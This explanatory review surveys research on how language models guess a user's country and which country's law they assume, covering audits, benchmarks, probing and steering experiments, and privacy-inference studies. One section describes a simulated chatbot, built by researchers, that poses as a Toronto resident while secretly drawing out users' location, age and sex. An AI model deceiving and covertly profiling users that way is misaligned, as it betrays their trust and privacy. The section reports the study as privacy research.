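When Miao and colleagues asked models for the user's country in conversations without cues, most answers were "unknown", even though the instructions called for a country name. The larger Qwen model instead named the United States 94% of the time, while the smaller one did not guess.

Without location cues, the models preferred metric units, which would be wrong for most Americans. For prices, however, Gemini used dollars every time, and the other models behaved similarly.

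These results don't fit together if a model forms one estimate of the user's country and bases its answer on it. Miao and colleagues express that ideal as

P(y | X) = Σ_B P(y | X, B) × P(B | X)

The probability of an answer y, given the conversation X, is the average of its probabilities under each possible background B, weighted by how likely that background is. In the task itself, the model also receives the picture. If a model assigns a 94% probability to a user being American and associates Americans with Fahrenheit, it should answer in Fahrenheit about 94% of the time. A model that names the United States but answers in Celsius is not producing its answer this way. Asking an assistant "Which country do you think I'm in?" is therefore a poor way to find out which country's law its next answer will follow.

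The questions about times of day show why it matters to check the direction of a change. Miao and colleagues showed Gemini pictures of clocks and asked it to choose a word such as "evening" or "night". Adding one cue changed an "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries, so Gemini wasn't adapting its answer to any particular country. A test like AmbrQA, which measures only whether paired answers differ, can't rule out this kind of change.

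When users write in their own language, a model is more likely to act on its guess about their country, but it doesn't always do so. In a small follow-up on prices, Miao and colleagues translated conversations into Korean, French and Portuguese. The larger Qwen model easily named South Korea, France and Brazil from the language, but with no other cue it still gave prices in American dollars 29% of the time. With two more cues, that fell to 5%. The test counted France as the right answer for French, so a model lost no points for overlooking users in Belgium or Senegal.

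### Stating the country compared with writing in its language

A second line of research compares how models respond to a stated country and to the language alone. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions with two options, one American and one from another country. For example, a model might have to say whether "George" or "Sergey" was the more common name "here". They compared the models' answers to English questions that began "I live in Russia" with their answers to the same questions in Russian with no country named. They also tested Turkish, French and Bengali.

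Most models did better when the prompt stated the country, usually by more than ten percentage points. The largest difference was 68 points, for a small multilingual model called Aya-8b on Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps, such as 20 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 against 37 for the 8-billion-parameter version. So the models had much of the local knowledge, but often didn't use it when a question was in the local language and didn't name the country. Without a stated country, GPT-4o, a former flagship model of OpenAI, declined to guess on 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names.

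Adding a single word from the culture, such as a local dish, city or currency, greatly reduced the gap in every model. In CAPRI, one cue had much less effect on the choice of units. The studies' designs may explain the difference. Veselovsky and colleagues put the word directly before a question with two options, one of which came from the same culture as the word. In CAPRI, the cue appears earlier in a conversation about something else, and the model has to come up with the unit itself. Legal questions are probably closer to CAPRI, because a user may mention her GP several messages before she asks about pepper spray, and she won't list the possible laws.

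### What researchers have found inside models

Indirect intervention avoided the need to find B inside the model. Some researchers have since tried to find and change such information directly. As a model processes a message, it represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them in a series of steps called layers. Any information about the user that affects the answer has to pass through these numbers.

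Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for representations of four user attributes in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They generated 13,900 conversations with imaginary users whose attributes they had chosen. They then trained *linear probes*, simple programs that multiply each of the model's activations by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability. On conversations held back from training, the best probes identified each attribute at least 94% of the time. The system was less accurate with 19 human volunteers, correctly identifying their age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns of conversation.

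Changing the activations also changed the answers. When a user asked about transport to Hawaii, the model's first answer included both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues altered the activations to represent a user of low socioeconomic status, the answer was that there were no direct flights. Whether direct flights exist doesn't depend on a passenger's wealth, so altering the inferred attribute had changed a factual claim as well as the advice. If a model represents a user's country in a similar way, a wrong inference could change its statement of the law.

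Reading an attribute is also a slightly different task from changing its effect. Chen and colleagues trained one set of probes at the point where the model was about to name the attribute, and another where it was about to answer the user's request. The first set was better at identifying attributes, but the second was better at changing the answers. For gender, altering the activations along the first probe's weights produced the intended change on 24 of 30 test questions, compared with 28 for the second probe. That difference is small, but the second set also did better for the other three attributes. CAPRI showed a similar gap between naming a country and using it.

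Veselovsky and colleagues studied place more directly. In Gemma2-9b, a small Google model, they first located the layers that mattered by copying activations from one prompt into another and observing how the answer changed. Local answers emerged between layers 23 and 30, both when the prompt stated a country and when only its language hinted at one, though language had the weaker effect.

They then calculated a *steering vector*, the average difference between the activations for prompts that stated a country and the same prompts without it. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations pushes the model towards that country:

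new activations = old activations + α × v

Here v is the vector and α sets how strongly it is applied. When language was the only cue, the model chose the local answer to questions about Turkey 56% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Applying the vector raised this to 70%, and stating the country raised it to 91%. A vector calculated only from questions about names also improved answers about cities, so the model appears to represent something broader than a list of facts about each country.

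That broader concept the vector represents may not be location. The vector came from prompts such as "I live in Turkey", but the test questions were about names, cities and culture, and the same answers would suit a Turkish family in Berlin or Ankara. A model could answer them all correctly and still wrongly apply Turkish law to the family in Berlin.

Neither study concerns legal location, because Chen and colleagues did not probe for location and Veselovsky and colleagues did not test questions of law. To find out whether a model represents the jurisdiction a user needs, researchers would have to use conversations in which language and legal location differ, such as a message in Polish from someone subject to Canadian law. They could then change the suspected representation and see whether the answer about pepper spray changes too.

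## Which country do assistants assume when only the language gives a hint?

When the only cue in a short legal question is its language, an assistant that answers for one country has to use its default. Researchers can identify this default by asking questions that name no place and recording which country's rules the model gives.

### An audit in English and Chinese

Wang and Suresh tested this for law and public administration. They wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as income tax, unemployment insurance, criminal investigations and freedom of religion, and removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies. A bilingual researcher produced each prompt in English and Chinese. Seven models answered them, four from US developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B).

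Each model received every prompt three times: with no added system prompt, with one telling it to be a helpful assistant and answer concisely, and with one telling it to give a single best answer. This produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator labelled each answer by the country whose rules it mainly relied on, without seeing which model had written it. An answer that cited the IRS, the US tax agency, counted as American even if it never named the United States. Answers that compared countries without settling on one had their own label, as did answers that kept to general principles.

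The table gives the percentage of answers with each label, leaving out the "helpful" condition.

| System prompt | Models' origin | Prompt language | US | China | One other place | Several countries | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | US | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| None added | US | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
| None added | China | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
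| None added | China | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| Single answer | US | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| Single answer | US | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
| Single answer | China | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Single answer | China | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

With no added prompt, the US-developed models applied US law to 29.2% of English prompts and Chinese law to 42.9% of Chinese ones. They almost never applied Chinese law to English prompts or US law to Chinese ones. The "helpful" prompt made little difference to these models. In all three conditions, all seven models applied US law more often to English prompts and Chinese law more often to Chinese ones. The country a model assumes therefore depends more on the language of the message than on the developer's nationality.

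English was the weaker signal. The models answered most English prompts with a comparison of countries or a general explanation, which at least avoids presenting US law to a user in Leeds as her own. When told to give a single answer, the models dropped most of this caution, and the share of English prompts answered with US law rose from about 24% to 74.5% across all seven models.

The same instruction hardly changed the answers to the Chinese prompts. The share answered with Chinese law went from about 51% to 53.3%, because an increase among the US-developed models offset a fall among the Chinese ones. The Chinese models gave more general answers instead, possibly because a very short answer has less room for the ministry or statute from which the annotator could have identified the country.

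The single-answer condition may be closer to ordinary use than it looks. A company can tell its assistant to keep replies brief, and a question like "Can I carry pepper spray?" invites a yes or no more than a topic like "Legal protections for freedom of religion or belief" does. An American default would also be dangerous on some topics. A user in Lahore who asks in English whether the law protects people who criticise a religion could be told about the US First Amendment, even though Pakistan's blasphemy law applies to her.

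Across the three conditions combined, the share of English prompts answered with US law was 53.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, 49.4% for Llama, 43.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.0% for GPT-5.4. The share of Chinese prompts answered with Chinese law was 68.3% for Qwen3.5-9B and 37.8% for Qwen3-8B.

### How far the audit can be trusted

The direction of the result is secure for these models and prompts, since it held when Wang and Suresh repeated the analysis leaving out one model at a time, then one subject area at a time. The size of the effect is less certain. With no added prompt, the US-developed models answered with Chinese law 42.5 percentage points more often when prompted in Chinese than in English, but the 95% interval is wide, from 17.1 to 65.0 points, because the group has only four models.

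One person labelled all the answers. A second coder labelled 150 of them independently and agreed on 125, or 83.3%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement). This is high enough to rule out labelling error as the cause of differences as large as those between English and Chinese, but a gap of two or three points could be noise.

The prompts are a bigger limitation. They are noun phrases, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", which few people would type when they have a problem with an employer. Such phrases read like encyclopedia headings and may lead an assistant to survey several countries. None of the 60 prompts concerns drugs, firearms or abortion.

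Some prompts also contain cues that the researchers meant to exclude. Two English prompts use the American spelling "labor", and another mentions value-added tax, which the United States does not have. The Chinese prompts are in simplified characters, which make Taiwan and Hong Kong less likely, and one uses the mainland's legal term for a review of an official decision. Part of the apparent effect of Chinese may therefore come from script and vocabulary. Traditional characters might have produced fewer answers about mainland law.

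Wang and Suresh recorded which country an answer assumed, so the percentages are also not error rates. Whether the default does harm depends on who is asking, because an American user needs an answer about US law. The audit had no real users, so it could not measure that harm.

### A test in twelve languages

Mor-Lan and colleagues covered more languages with LocQA, a test of 44 questions such as "Is it illegal to carry pepper spray?", "What is the legal drinking age?" and "What is the national currency?" Annotators translated each question into 12 languages and looked up the answer for every country with at least a million native speakers of the language. This produced 2,156 question-answer pairs across 49 *locales*. Each locale pairs a language with a country, so Canada counts once for English and once for French.

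The researchers asked 32 models the questions without giving them instructions or naming a country. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read each reply and listed the answers it presented as correct. People who checked 80 of these judgments agreed with 92% of them.

Their measure of *global bias* is how much more often the American answer appears in replies to non-English questions than coincidence would explain:

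B_US = P_obs(US answer) − P_exp(US answer)

P_obs is the share of replies that include the American answer. P_exp is the share of local answers that match it. Subtracting P_exp is necessary because countries often share a rule. For example, Indonesia's drinking age is 21 in the LocQA data, so a reply of "21" in Indonesian is correct and doesn't show that the model assumed an American user.

In an invented example, four countries share a language and the test has two questions. One of the four has the American drinking age of 21, and two have the American emergency number, 911. The expected share is the average of 1/4 and 2/4, or 37.5%. If a model's reply about drinking includes "21" but its reply about emergencies doesn't include "911", the observed share is 50%. The global bias is 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125.

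In the real test, American answers appeared in 50% of replies to non-English questions, compared with an expected 26%, so the average bias was 0.24. Bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

### What the 50% contains

Half of the replies gave the American answer, but far fewer than half misled anyone. Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the replies by how the American answer got in:

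- *Intrusion* (17.5% of replies) means that the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one.
- *Selection* (8.7%) means that it chose an answer that is right in the United States and in some of the countries that share the language, but wrong in others. Replying "911" to a question in Spanish is right for Mexico and wrong for Spain.
- *Erasure* (6.5%) means that it replaced the local answer with the American one. Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, one model gave the date of the US Constitution.

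Most of the rest is coincidence, where the local and American answers are the same.

Intrusion is the most common of the three failures and the least harmful. In one published example, a Korean speaker asked for "my international phone code". The model replied that it depended on the location and gave the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. The United States is an odd inclusion for a question in Korean, but the reader can still pick out the right code. Erasure would apply the wrong country's law to a user without warning, and selection does the same to some users. Erasure and selection together make up about 15% of replies.

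LocQA gives no reason to think that models are less biased towards American answers on legal questions, even though its "Law" category shows little bias. American answers appeared there 58.9% of the time against an expected 53.8%, a bias of 0.05, while "State and Country" had the highest bias, at 0.30. But "Law" contains just three questions, on jaywalking, paid holidays and pepper spray. Two of them are yes-or-no questions, on which many countries share the American answer by coincidence, leaving little room for an excess. Other legal questions, on the drinking age, the minimum age for a driving licence, parental leave and turning right on a red light, are counted under "State and Country".

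### Countries that share a language

The second measure, *regional bias*, compares countries within one language. For a country c it is

B_R(c) = P_obs(c) / P_exp(c)

P_obs(c) is country c's share of all matches between a model's answers and the answers for countries that use the language. P_exp(c) is the share it would have if the model favoured no country. A score above 1 means the model gives that country's answers too often, and a score below 1 means it gives them too rarely.

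Suppose three countries share a language, but their answers differ on all ten questions in a test. Each country's expected share of the answers is one third. A model gives the first country's answer 8 times, the second's 3 times and the third's once, for a total of 12 because some replies list two answers. A country's score is its actual share divided by its expected share. The first country's share is 8/12, so it scores 2, while the second scores 0.75 and the third 0.25. A user in the third country gets her own country's answer in one of the ten replies.

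In Spanish, models gave too much weight to Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States, and too little to Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In English, they favoured the United States over Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. This matters a great deal for questions about abortion, because a woman in El Salvador who asks in Spanish could be told Spain's law.

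Countries where more people speak the language tended to score higher. The relationship is logarithmic, so a country with ten times as many speakers scores only about 0.19 higher. This relationship accounts for 41% of the variation in scores. Wealth and the amount each country publishes online may explain some of the rest, but Mor-Lan and colleagues did not test them.

Even when the prompt began with a line such as "Locale: Mexico", models sometimes gave the American answer. Stronger models made fewer mistakes on these prompts, but a larger share of their mistakes were American answers.

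### Why the two tests seem to disagree

Wang and Suresh found that Chinese prompts almost never led to answers based on US law (about 1% of answers with no added system prompt). LocQA, by Mor-Lan and colleagues, found a marked American bias across eleven languages other than English, including Chinese. Both findings can be right because the studies counted different things. Wang and Suresh labeled each answer with its main country only, while LocQA counts the American answer whenever a reply offers it as valid, even in a list.

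Four possible replies to the LocQA question "What is the national currency?", asked in Chinese, show the difference:

| Reply | Label under the audit's rules | American answer under LocQA's rules |
|---|---|---|
| "The yuan." | China | No |
| "It depends: the yuan in China, the US dollar in the United States, the yen in Japan." | Several countries | Yes |
| "The US dollar." | United States | Yes |
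| "Each country has its own." | General | No |

A model that always gave the second reply would show no American default in the audit but would have the highest possible count of American answers in LocQA.

The counting rules may not explain the whole gap. With no added system prompt, only about 12% of the audit's answers to Chinese prompts compared several countries without choosing one. Others may have put China first and also mentioned the United States, but the labels don't show how many. The LocQA figure is also an average over eleven languages, and Chinese prompts may get American answers less often than, say, Indonesian or Hebrew ones. The questions differ too, since a model can list five currencies in a line but would need several paragraphs to describe five systems of unemployment insurance.

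The audit's measure is closer to a user's risk of acting on the wrong law, while LocQA better captures how often the United States comes up when the user hasn't asked about it. In both tests, the United States is overrepresented in English.

### Tests with ordinary legal questions

The American default was already visible in 2023, when Ryan and Hardie, two lawyers at Britain's Open University, tested ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard for *ChatGPT, I Have a Legal Question?*. They asked six questions of the kind people bring to the university's free legal clinic, covering divorce, dismissal during pregnancy, a faulty washing machine, a noisy neighbour, an online purchase and unpaid child maintenance.

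Of the 24 first answers, 21% applied the wrong jurisdiction, usually the United States. Another 42% were too general to be useful, 25% were legally wrong, and 13% were correct. Bing's advice for a woman who had lost her job while pregnant was to speak to an "attorney" and file a lawsuit. In England she would normally have three months to bring a claim, and would first have to contact ACAS, the state conciliation service. In a shorter account for the public, *We asked ChatGPT for legal advice*, Ryan and Hardie wrote that the answers often relied on American law without making this obvious.

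They reported that about half of the queries in May 2023 led to answers based on American law, and that this was less common in October. The drop could come from the questions rather than from progress, because they asked three of the questions in May and the other three in October. Two of the October questions contained British cues, the spelling "neighbour" in one and a sum of £500 in the other. None of the May questions had anything comparable.

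The tools also had trouble distinguishing between jurisdictions within a country. ChatGPT 4 used the phrase "the law of the UK" in five of its six answers, including the one on divorce, although Scotland has its own divorce law. Ryan and Hardie point out that a reader in Scotland would be unlikely to notice. The study used only six questions, and the tools it tested have since been replaced or renamed, so it is now useful mainly as a record of what the mistake looks like in a full answer to the kind of question people really ask.

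Newer legal tests mostly don't measure which country a model assumes by default. *Place Matters* names Los Angeles, London or Sydney in each query, so the model doesn't have to assume a location. *CrossLex* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions on the law of China, California and Germany, and some of the wrong options come from confusing one jurisdiction with another. Each question has exactly one defensible answer, so the test can measure whether a model keeps the three bodies of law apart, but not which one it would assume for a user who named none. The British consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and warned of inaccurate and risky advice, which covers many kinds of error besides assuming the wrong country.

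The evidence for tax is anecdotal. Wang and Suresh cite a 2026 article in the magazine *CanadianSME* about accountants who had to correct AI guidance that applied US tax rules to Canadians. The article confirms that the mistake reaches real taxpayers but doesn't indicate how many. Wang and Suresh included several tax topics in their own prompts, so their audit is the best available evidence on defaults in tax as well as law, with the same caveat about noun phrases.

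### Proposed causes of the American default

The usual explanation is the models' training data. Wang and Suresh note that only about 8% of the text used to train Llama 3 was in languages other than English, and that much of the English on the web comes from the United States. A model would then associate "income tax" with the IRS, just as it associates "attorney" with American law. Similarly, Chinese legal terms may appear mostly alongside mainland Chinese institutions. Such associations would explain why Chinese-developed models also use US law for English prompts.

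It would also explain why English is the weaker cue. Many countries write about their law in English, so the language points to a mix of countries, with the United States as the largest part. Consistent with this, Veselovsky and colleagues found that models gave the American answer more reliably when an English prompt said the user lived in the United States than when it gave no location.

Wang and Suresh also suggest human feedback as a cause. Developers train assistants on example answers that people write and on people's ratings of replies. If many of these people are American, they may favor answers that sound right to an American.

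Both explanations are plausible, but the audit tests neither. Wang and Suresh say it cannot separate the effect of training text from the effects of human feedback, translation, or hidden instructions that companies add.

### What experiments have shown about causes

Mor-Lan and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of the later stages of training. They compared *base models*, which have only learned to continue text, with versions of the same models after *instruction tuning*, further training that teaches a model to respond to requests. Both versions first saw the same three solved examples, such as "What is 2+2?", so that the base models would understand the format. The tuned version had a higher American bias in every model family. Larger base models also had more of this bias than smaller ones, so some of it is present before instruction tuning.

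Tuning had the opposite effect on countries that share a language, tending to even them out so that Spain or France dominated less. The researchers attribute both changes to tuned models listing more answers per question. A longer list leaves more room for small countries, but it also tends to include the United States. Across models, the increase in the number of answers correlated strongly with the increase in American bias (0.95). Its correlation with the fall in regional bias was 0.47, weak enough to be due to chance.

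Instruction tuning as a whole therefore raises the count of American answers, but we can't tell whether American raters are responsible, because tuning combines several kinds of training and the researchers did not vary who wrote or rated the examples. If the extra American answers come from longer lists, much of the increase is intrusion, which misleads fewer people than one would expect from the score.

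*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) is the best experiment on training text. It trained pairs of small models from scratch on the same English-language news articles. One model in each pair received every article with its web address, country and continent at the top, and the other received only the article. The researchers then asked questions such as "Which agency releases census numbers?" twice, naming a different country each time, and checked whether the model's preference moved towards the right answer for each country.

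Both models in a pair received the country at this stage, so any difference had to come from training. At three billion parameters, the model trained with the source of its articles switched correctly on 24.13% of the question pairs, compared with 21.36% for the model trained without it. The one-billion-parameter models scored 7.78% and 6.04%, respectively. The gains are small, and the researchers trained each model only once, but the results show that stripping the source from each document, as many developers do when preparing text, removes information that helps a model learn which fact belongs to which country.

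Mukherjee and colleagues also left whole continents out of the training text. The resulting models were worse at predicting news from the missing continent, and labelling the articles by country did not make up for the loss. Likewise, better labels will not teach a model Malian law if its training text contains little about it.

Neither result shows that an excess of American text produces the American default. To show that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different proportions of American and other English text and ask them legal questions that name no country. The *MAPLE* models had at most three billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial assistant has, and Mukherjee and colleagues could not afford to test whether the effect of source labels persists in larger models.

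## How accurate are guesses made from real messages?

An American default would do little harm if assistants could tell where their users were. Most of the tests described so far can't show whether assistants can do this, because researchers or models wrote the text and chose which cues to include. People writing for their own purposes may name a place in the first line or go months without naming one. The best evidence on such writing comes from Reddit posts and from ChatGPT histories that users donated to researchers.

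### Locating people before ChatGPT

Researchers were guessing where people lived from their posts well before ChatGPT existed. Twitter was convenient because some users attached coordinates to their tweets, so researchers could check their guesses against a known location. They trained a program on posts from known places to learn which words were typical of each, such as the names of local teams, roads and dishes. The program then compared a new user's posts with every place on its list.

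Researchers often scored these programs by distance, such as the share of users placed within 100 miles of home. Distance is a poor measure for legal purposes. A program that confuses Detroit with Windsor, Ontario, across the river, is off by a mile or two but picks the wrong country's law on pepper spray. Placing a Torontonian in Vancouver is an error of about 2,000 miles, yet it doesn't change the answer.

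Each program could also do only the task it had trained for. From 2013 to 2018, PAN, a yearly competition in analysing who wrote a text, included tasks on guessing authors' traits. These mostly used tweets and a few traits such as age and gender. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) call a shortage of labelled data for anything else a major obstacle. They also asked GPT-4 to guess each author's gender from tweets in the 2018 competition. It was right 90.2% of the time without any training on the tweets, while the best specialised program in the competition had scored 82.21% on a different sample.

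*The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) still uses the older method, labelling Reddit users by location with a combination of models trained on people who had said where they live. The models named the right US state in 75.4% of 6,413 test cases. When the researchers masked parts of the text, wrong guesses tended to land in a nearby state, where the law may differ. For example, Illinois allows abortion and recreational cannabis, while neighbouring Indiana prohibits cannabis and nearly all abortions. When no state was clearly the most likely, the project recorded only a broader area. The test cases may be easier than average, since people who say where they live may mention their surroundings more often than others.

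### Reddit profiles and GPT-4

In their main experiment, Staab and colleagues ran the first large test of whether general-purpose language models could infer personal facts from real posts. They gave nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, 5,814 comments that 520 Reddit users had written from 2012 to early 2016, about 11 per user. The prompt proposed a "guessing game" in which the model had to reason step by step and then give its three best guesses for each of several attributes, such as income, age and current place of living. In an example that the researchers wrote to resemble the real comments, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 guessed Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

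GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time across eight attributes, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 51% and the largest 66%. For location alone, GPT-4's first guess was right 86.2% of the time.

The location score is stricter than a country score would be. The people who labelled the profiles recorded the most exact place they could, such as San Francisco. A guess of "Canada" for someone in Vancouver went into a separate category for less precise answers and did not count as correct, though it would have been enough for a question about pepper spray. GPT-4's accuracy on countries was therefore probably higher than 86.2%.

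The labels are a weaker point because nobody asked the Reddit users where they lived. The researchers inferred the labels from the profiles, using search engines and the names of the forums, which the models did not see. They rated their certainty and scored the models only on labels they were at least "quite certain" about. When two of them labelled the same profiles, they agreed on 222 of 246 such labels. The 86.2% therefore measures agreement with a careful reader. If a Polish emigrant in Toronto wrote about Warsaw so often that the reader placed her in Poland, a model that made the same mistake would be marked correct.

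The scoring also left out users whose location the readers couldn't determine. The readers found a location for 251 of the 520 users and were certain enough about 232 of them. GPT-4 was right about some 200 of those. If it had been wrong about all the other users in the sample, its overall accuracy would have been 38%. The true figure is surely higher, since a model can recognise a street or a local drink that a reader misses, but the published figure covers fewer than half the users. Of the 251 locations, 73 were stated explicitly in the text. The researchers had also sampled from forums likely to contain personal details, including ones about Houston and Scotland, where people write about those places.

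Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that masks the places, organisations, events, dates and currencies it detects. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Slang, habits and indirect descriptions, along with any names the tool missed, were still enough to place more than half of these users. A short legal question can also lack names, but it doesn't come with ten other comments that might contain local slang.

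*SynthPAI*, by Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, repeated the exercise with more than 7,800 comments that language models wrote in the voices of 300 invented people. GPT-4 again scored above 80% on location. The similar result makes the synthetic comments a useful substitute when privacy rules out real posts, but it adds little evidence about real messages.

### A chatbot that steers the conversation

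An assistant can ask questions that draw out cues. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that acted as an engaging conversation partner while secretly trying to discover the user's location, age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, and the researchers told the simulated users not to reveal any of the three. In 224 conversations based on 20 invented profiles, the chatbot guessed the user's location correctly 60.3% of the time.

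In one conversation, the simulated user was a software engineer in Zurich. The chatbot claimed to live in Toronto, chatted about snow, and asked what winter was like where the user lived. The user mentioned alpine peaks, fondue, Christmas markets and glühwein (mulled wine). The chatbot was then "almost certain" that the user came from a mountainous part of Europe. Several countries fit that description, so a user can share many details without revealing their jurisdiction.

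The 60.3% shows that the method can work, but it is a poor estimate of how often the method would succeed with real users. A model playing a Zurich engineer tends to include Swiss details in its answers because it is instructed to reflect its profile. Real users may discuss only their code and give no clues about where they live.

### ChatGPT histories from four countries

The evidence closest to ordinary assistant use comes from Zaman and Garimella's *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026). In February 2026 they paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and fill in a survey asking for their age, gender and country of residence. After dropping people with ten messages or fewer, they had 1,057 users. Unlike the Reddit study, this one had users' own reports of where they lived.

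The researchers discarded ChatGPT's replies and removed messages in which users described themselves. They gave the remaining messages to Llama 3.3 70B and asked it to predict each user's country of residence and explain its choice in two or three sentences. The model could name any country. They repeated this with the first 5% of each history, then the first 10%, and so on up to the whole history.

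Their headline result for country is a weighted F1 of 0.86. F1 combines two other measures. *Recall* is the share of people from a country whom the model places there, and *precision* is the share of those it places there who really live there. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For India, precision was 0.88 and recall 0.95, so F1 was about 0.91. The weighted figure averages the four countries' scores in proportion to their numbers of users.

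The model placed 81.1% of users correctly. Its weighted F1 was higher, at 0.86, because it placed 124 users outside the four countries in the average. For example, placing a Nigerian in the United States lowered Nigeria's recall but did not lower precision for any of the four countries.

Recall differed greatly between the countries. The last two columns below are estimates from the rounded recall figures.

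| Country | Users | Recall | Placed correctly | Misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 205 | 0.81 | about 166 | about 39 |
| India | 456 | 0.95 | about 433 | about 23 |
| Nigeria | 206 | 0.75 | about 155 | about 51 |
| Pakistan | 190 | 0.53 | about 101 | about 89 |

Guesses were wrong for 1 in 20 Indian users and nearly 1 in 2 Pakistani users. The average accuracy looks good partly because Indians made up 43% of the group. If the group had included equal numbers from each country and recall for each country had stayed the same, accuracy would have been 76%.

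Brazil's precision was 0.98, so almost everyone the model placed in Brazil lived there. Portuguese explains much of this. But the group included nobody from Portugal, Angola or Mozambique, and the model placed no one there, so the test wouldn't have penalized a model for assuming that every Portuguese speaker lived in Brazil. The fifth of Brazilians the model missed may write to ChatGPT mainly in English, though the published scores don't show this.

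Precision depends on who is in the group, so the study's figure doesn't carry over to an assistant's real users. In this test the model wrongly placed about 59 of the 601 non-Indians in India, or roughly 10%. Suppose that 15 of every 100 users need Indian law, as in the invented prior from the pepper-spray example, and that the model still recognises 95% of them and wrongly places 10% of the other users in India. Only about 63% of the people it placed in India would then belong there, compared with 88% in the study. The real figure could well be higher, since the model might seldom mistake an American for an Indian, but we can't tell from a test that included no Americans.

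### What the filter left in the messages

Zaman and Garimella describe the histories as sanitized and attribute the model's success to style and topic. Their introduction mentions a program that removes named entities, such as people, places and organisations. According to the methods section, however, that program only marked messages for a separate count of what users disclose, and it processed only English. Another filter, also run by Llama 3.3 70B, selected the messages to remove.

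Under that filter's instructions, which appear in the appendix, the model should flag messages in which users reveal their own age, gender, family role, religion or background, such as "I am 25" or "As an Indian". The instructions contain no rule about places or currencies, so a model that follows them would let through a request for a good electrician in Lagos or for help with a budget in naira.

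The filter probably removed some place names. The researchers say they sorted the messages it flagged into 20 categories, and 11% of the sorted messages fell under "location and mobility". But according to another version of the paper, currencies and cultural references got past the filter, and some users asked about the JEE, an Indian university entrance exam. That version attributes most of the correct predictions to direct markers like these, together with the language of the messages.

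The 81.1% is therefore the model's accuracy on histories with only some of the location clues removed, so it doesn't show that writing style alone reveals a country. This matters less for an assistant trying to find the right law than for a claim about anonymity, because real users do mention Lagos and naira. The model might have scored higher if nothing had been removed.

### What the model mistook people for

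The paper's introduction says that the model misidentified about a quarter of Nigerians and half of Pakistanis "as American or British". The published totals don't support those fractions, but they do support the abstract's weaker claim that the model "often" made this mistake.

The model misjudged the location of about 140 Nigerians and Pakistanis. Across all four countries, it placed 98 users in the United States and 15 in the United Kingdom. Even if all 113 were Nigerian or Pakistani, it must have placed at least about 27 of the misjudged users from those two countries somewhere else.

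In many of the other errors, the model wrongly placed users in India. A precision of 0.88 means that 12% of the users it placed there, about 59 people, lived in one of the other three countries. Pakistan is the most likely source of these errors, because it shares rupees, lakhs, cricket and much everyday vocabulary with India. According to the other version of the paper, the model also needed more text to recognise Pakistanis because it confused them with Indians. If none of the 59 were Pakistani, almost two-thirds of the model's errors on Brazilians and Nigerians would have been guesses of India, which is hard to believe.

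The totals allow a wide range for the share of Pakistanis who were read as American or British. If all 59 or so were Pakistani, that share is at most 16%, or about 30 people. If none were, it could be as high as 47%. Half of Pakistani users were misread, but almost certainly fewer than half were taken for Americans or Britons.

Both mistakes are dangerous for a Pakistani asking about blasphemy, because either country's law would lead them to underestimate the risk. Under Pakistan's penal code, insulting the Prophet Muhammad is punishable by death. India's main provision on insulting religion carries up to three years in prison, and the US Constitution protects such speech.

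The model's written explanations suggest why it tended to place English speakers in the United States. Zaman and Garimella read 200 of its explanations for country guesses and found that it often treated technical skill as a sign of a Western user and fluent English as a sign of an American. It did this mainly when a history lacked a local currency, script or slang. The researchers point out that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the errors are consistent with these explanations. Of the 124 guesses outside the four countries, 79% were the United States. This resembles the American default that Wang and Suresh found for English prompts, except that here the model had a whole history and was directly told to work out where the person lived.

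A software developer in Lagos who has spent months asking about Python in fluent English would be at particular risk of being mistaken for an American. If she asked whether she may keep a gun at home, a model that made this mistake might tell her about a constitutional right she does not have.

### The first 5% of a history

According to the paper's abstract, most of the signal about a user's country is already present in the first 5% of their history. The model identified the correct country for 58.6% of users from that much text, compared with 81.1% from the whole history, so the first 5% was enough to reach nearly three-quarters of its final accuracy.

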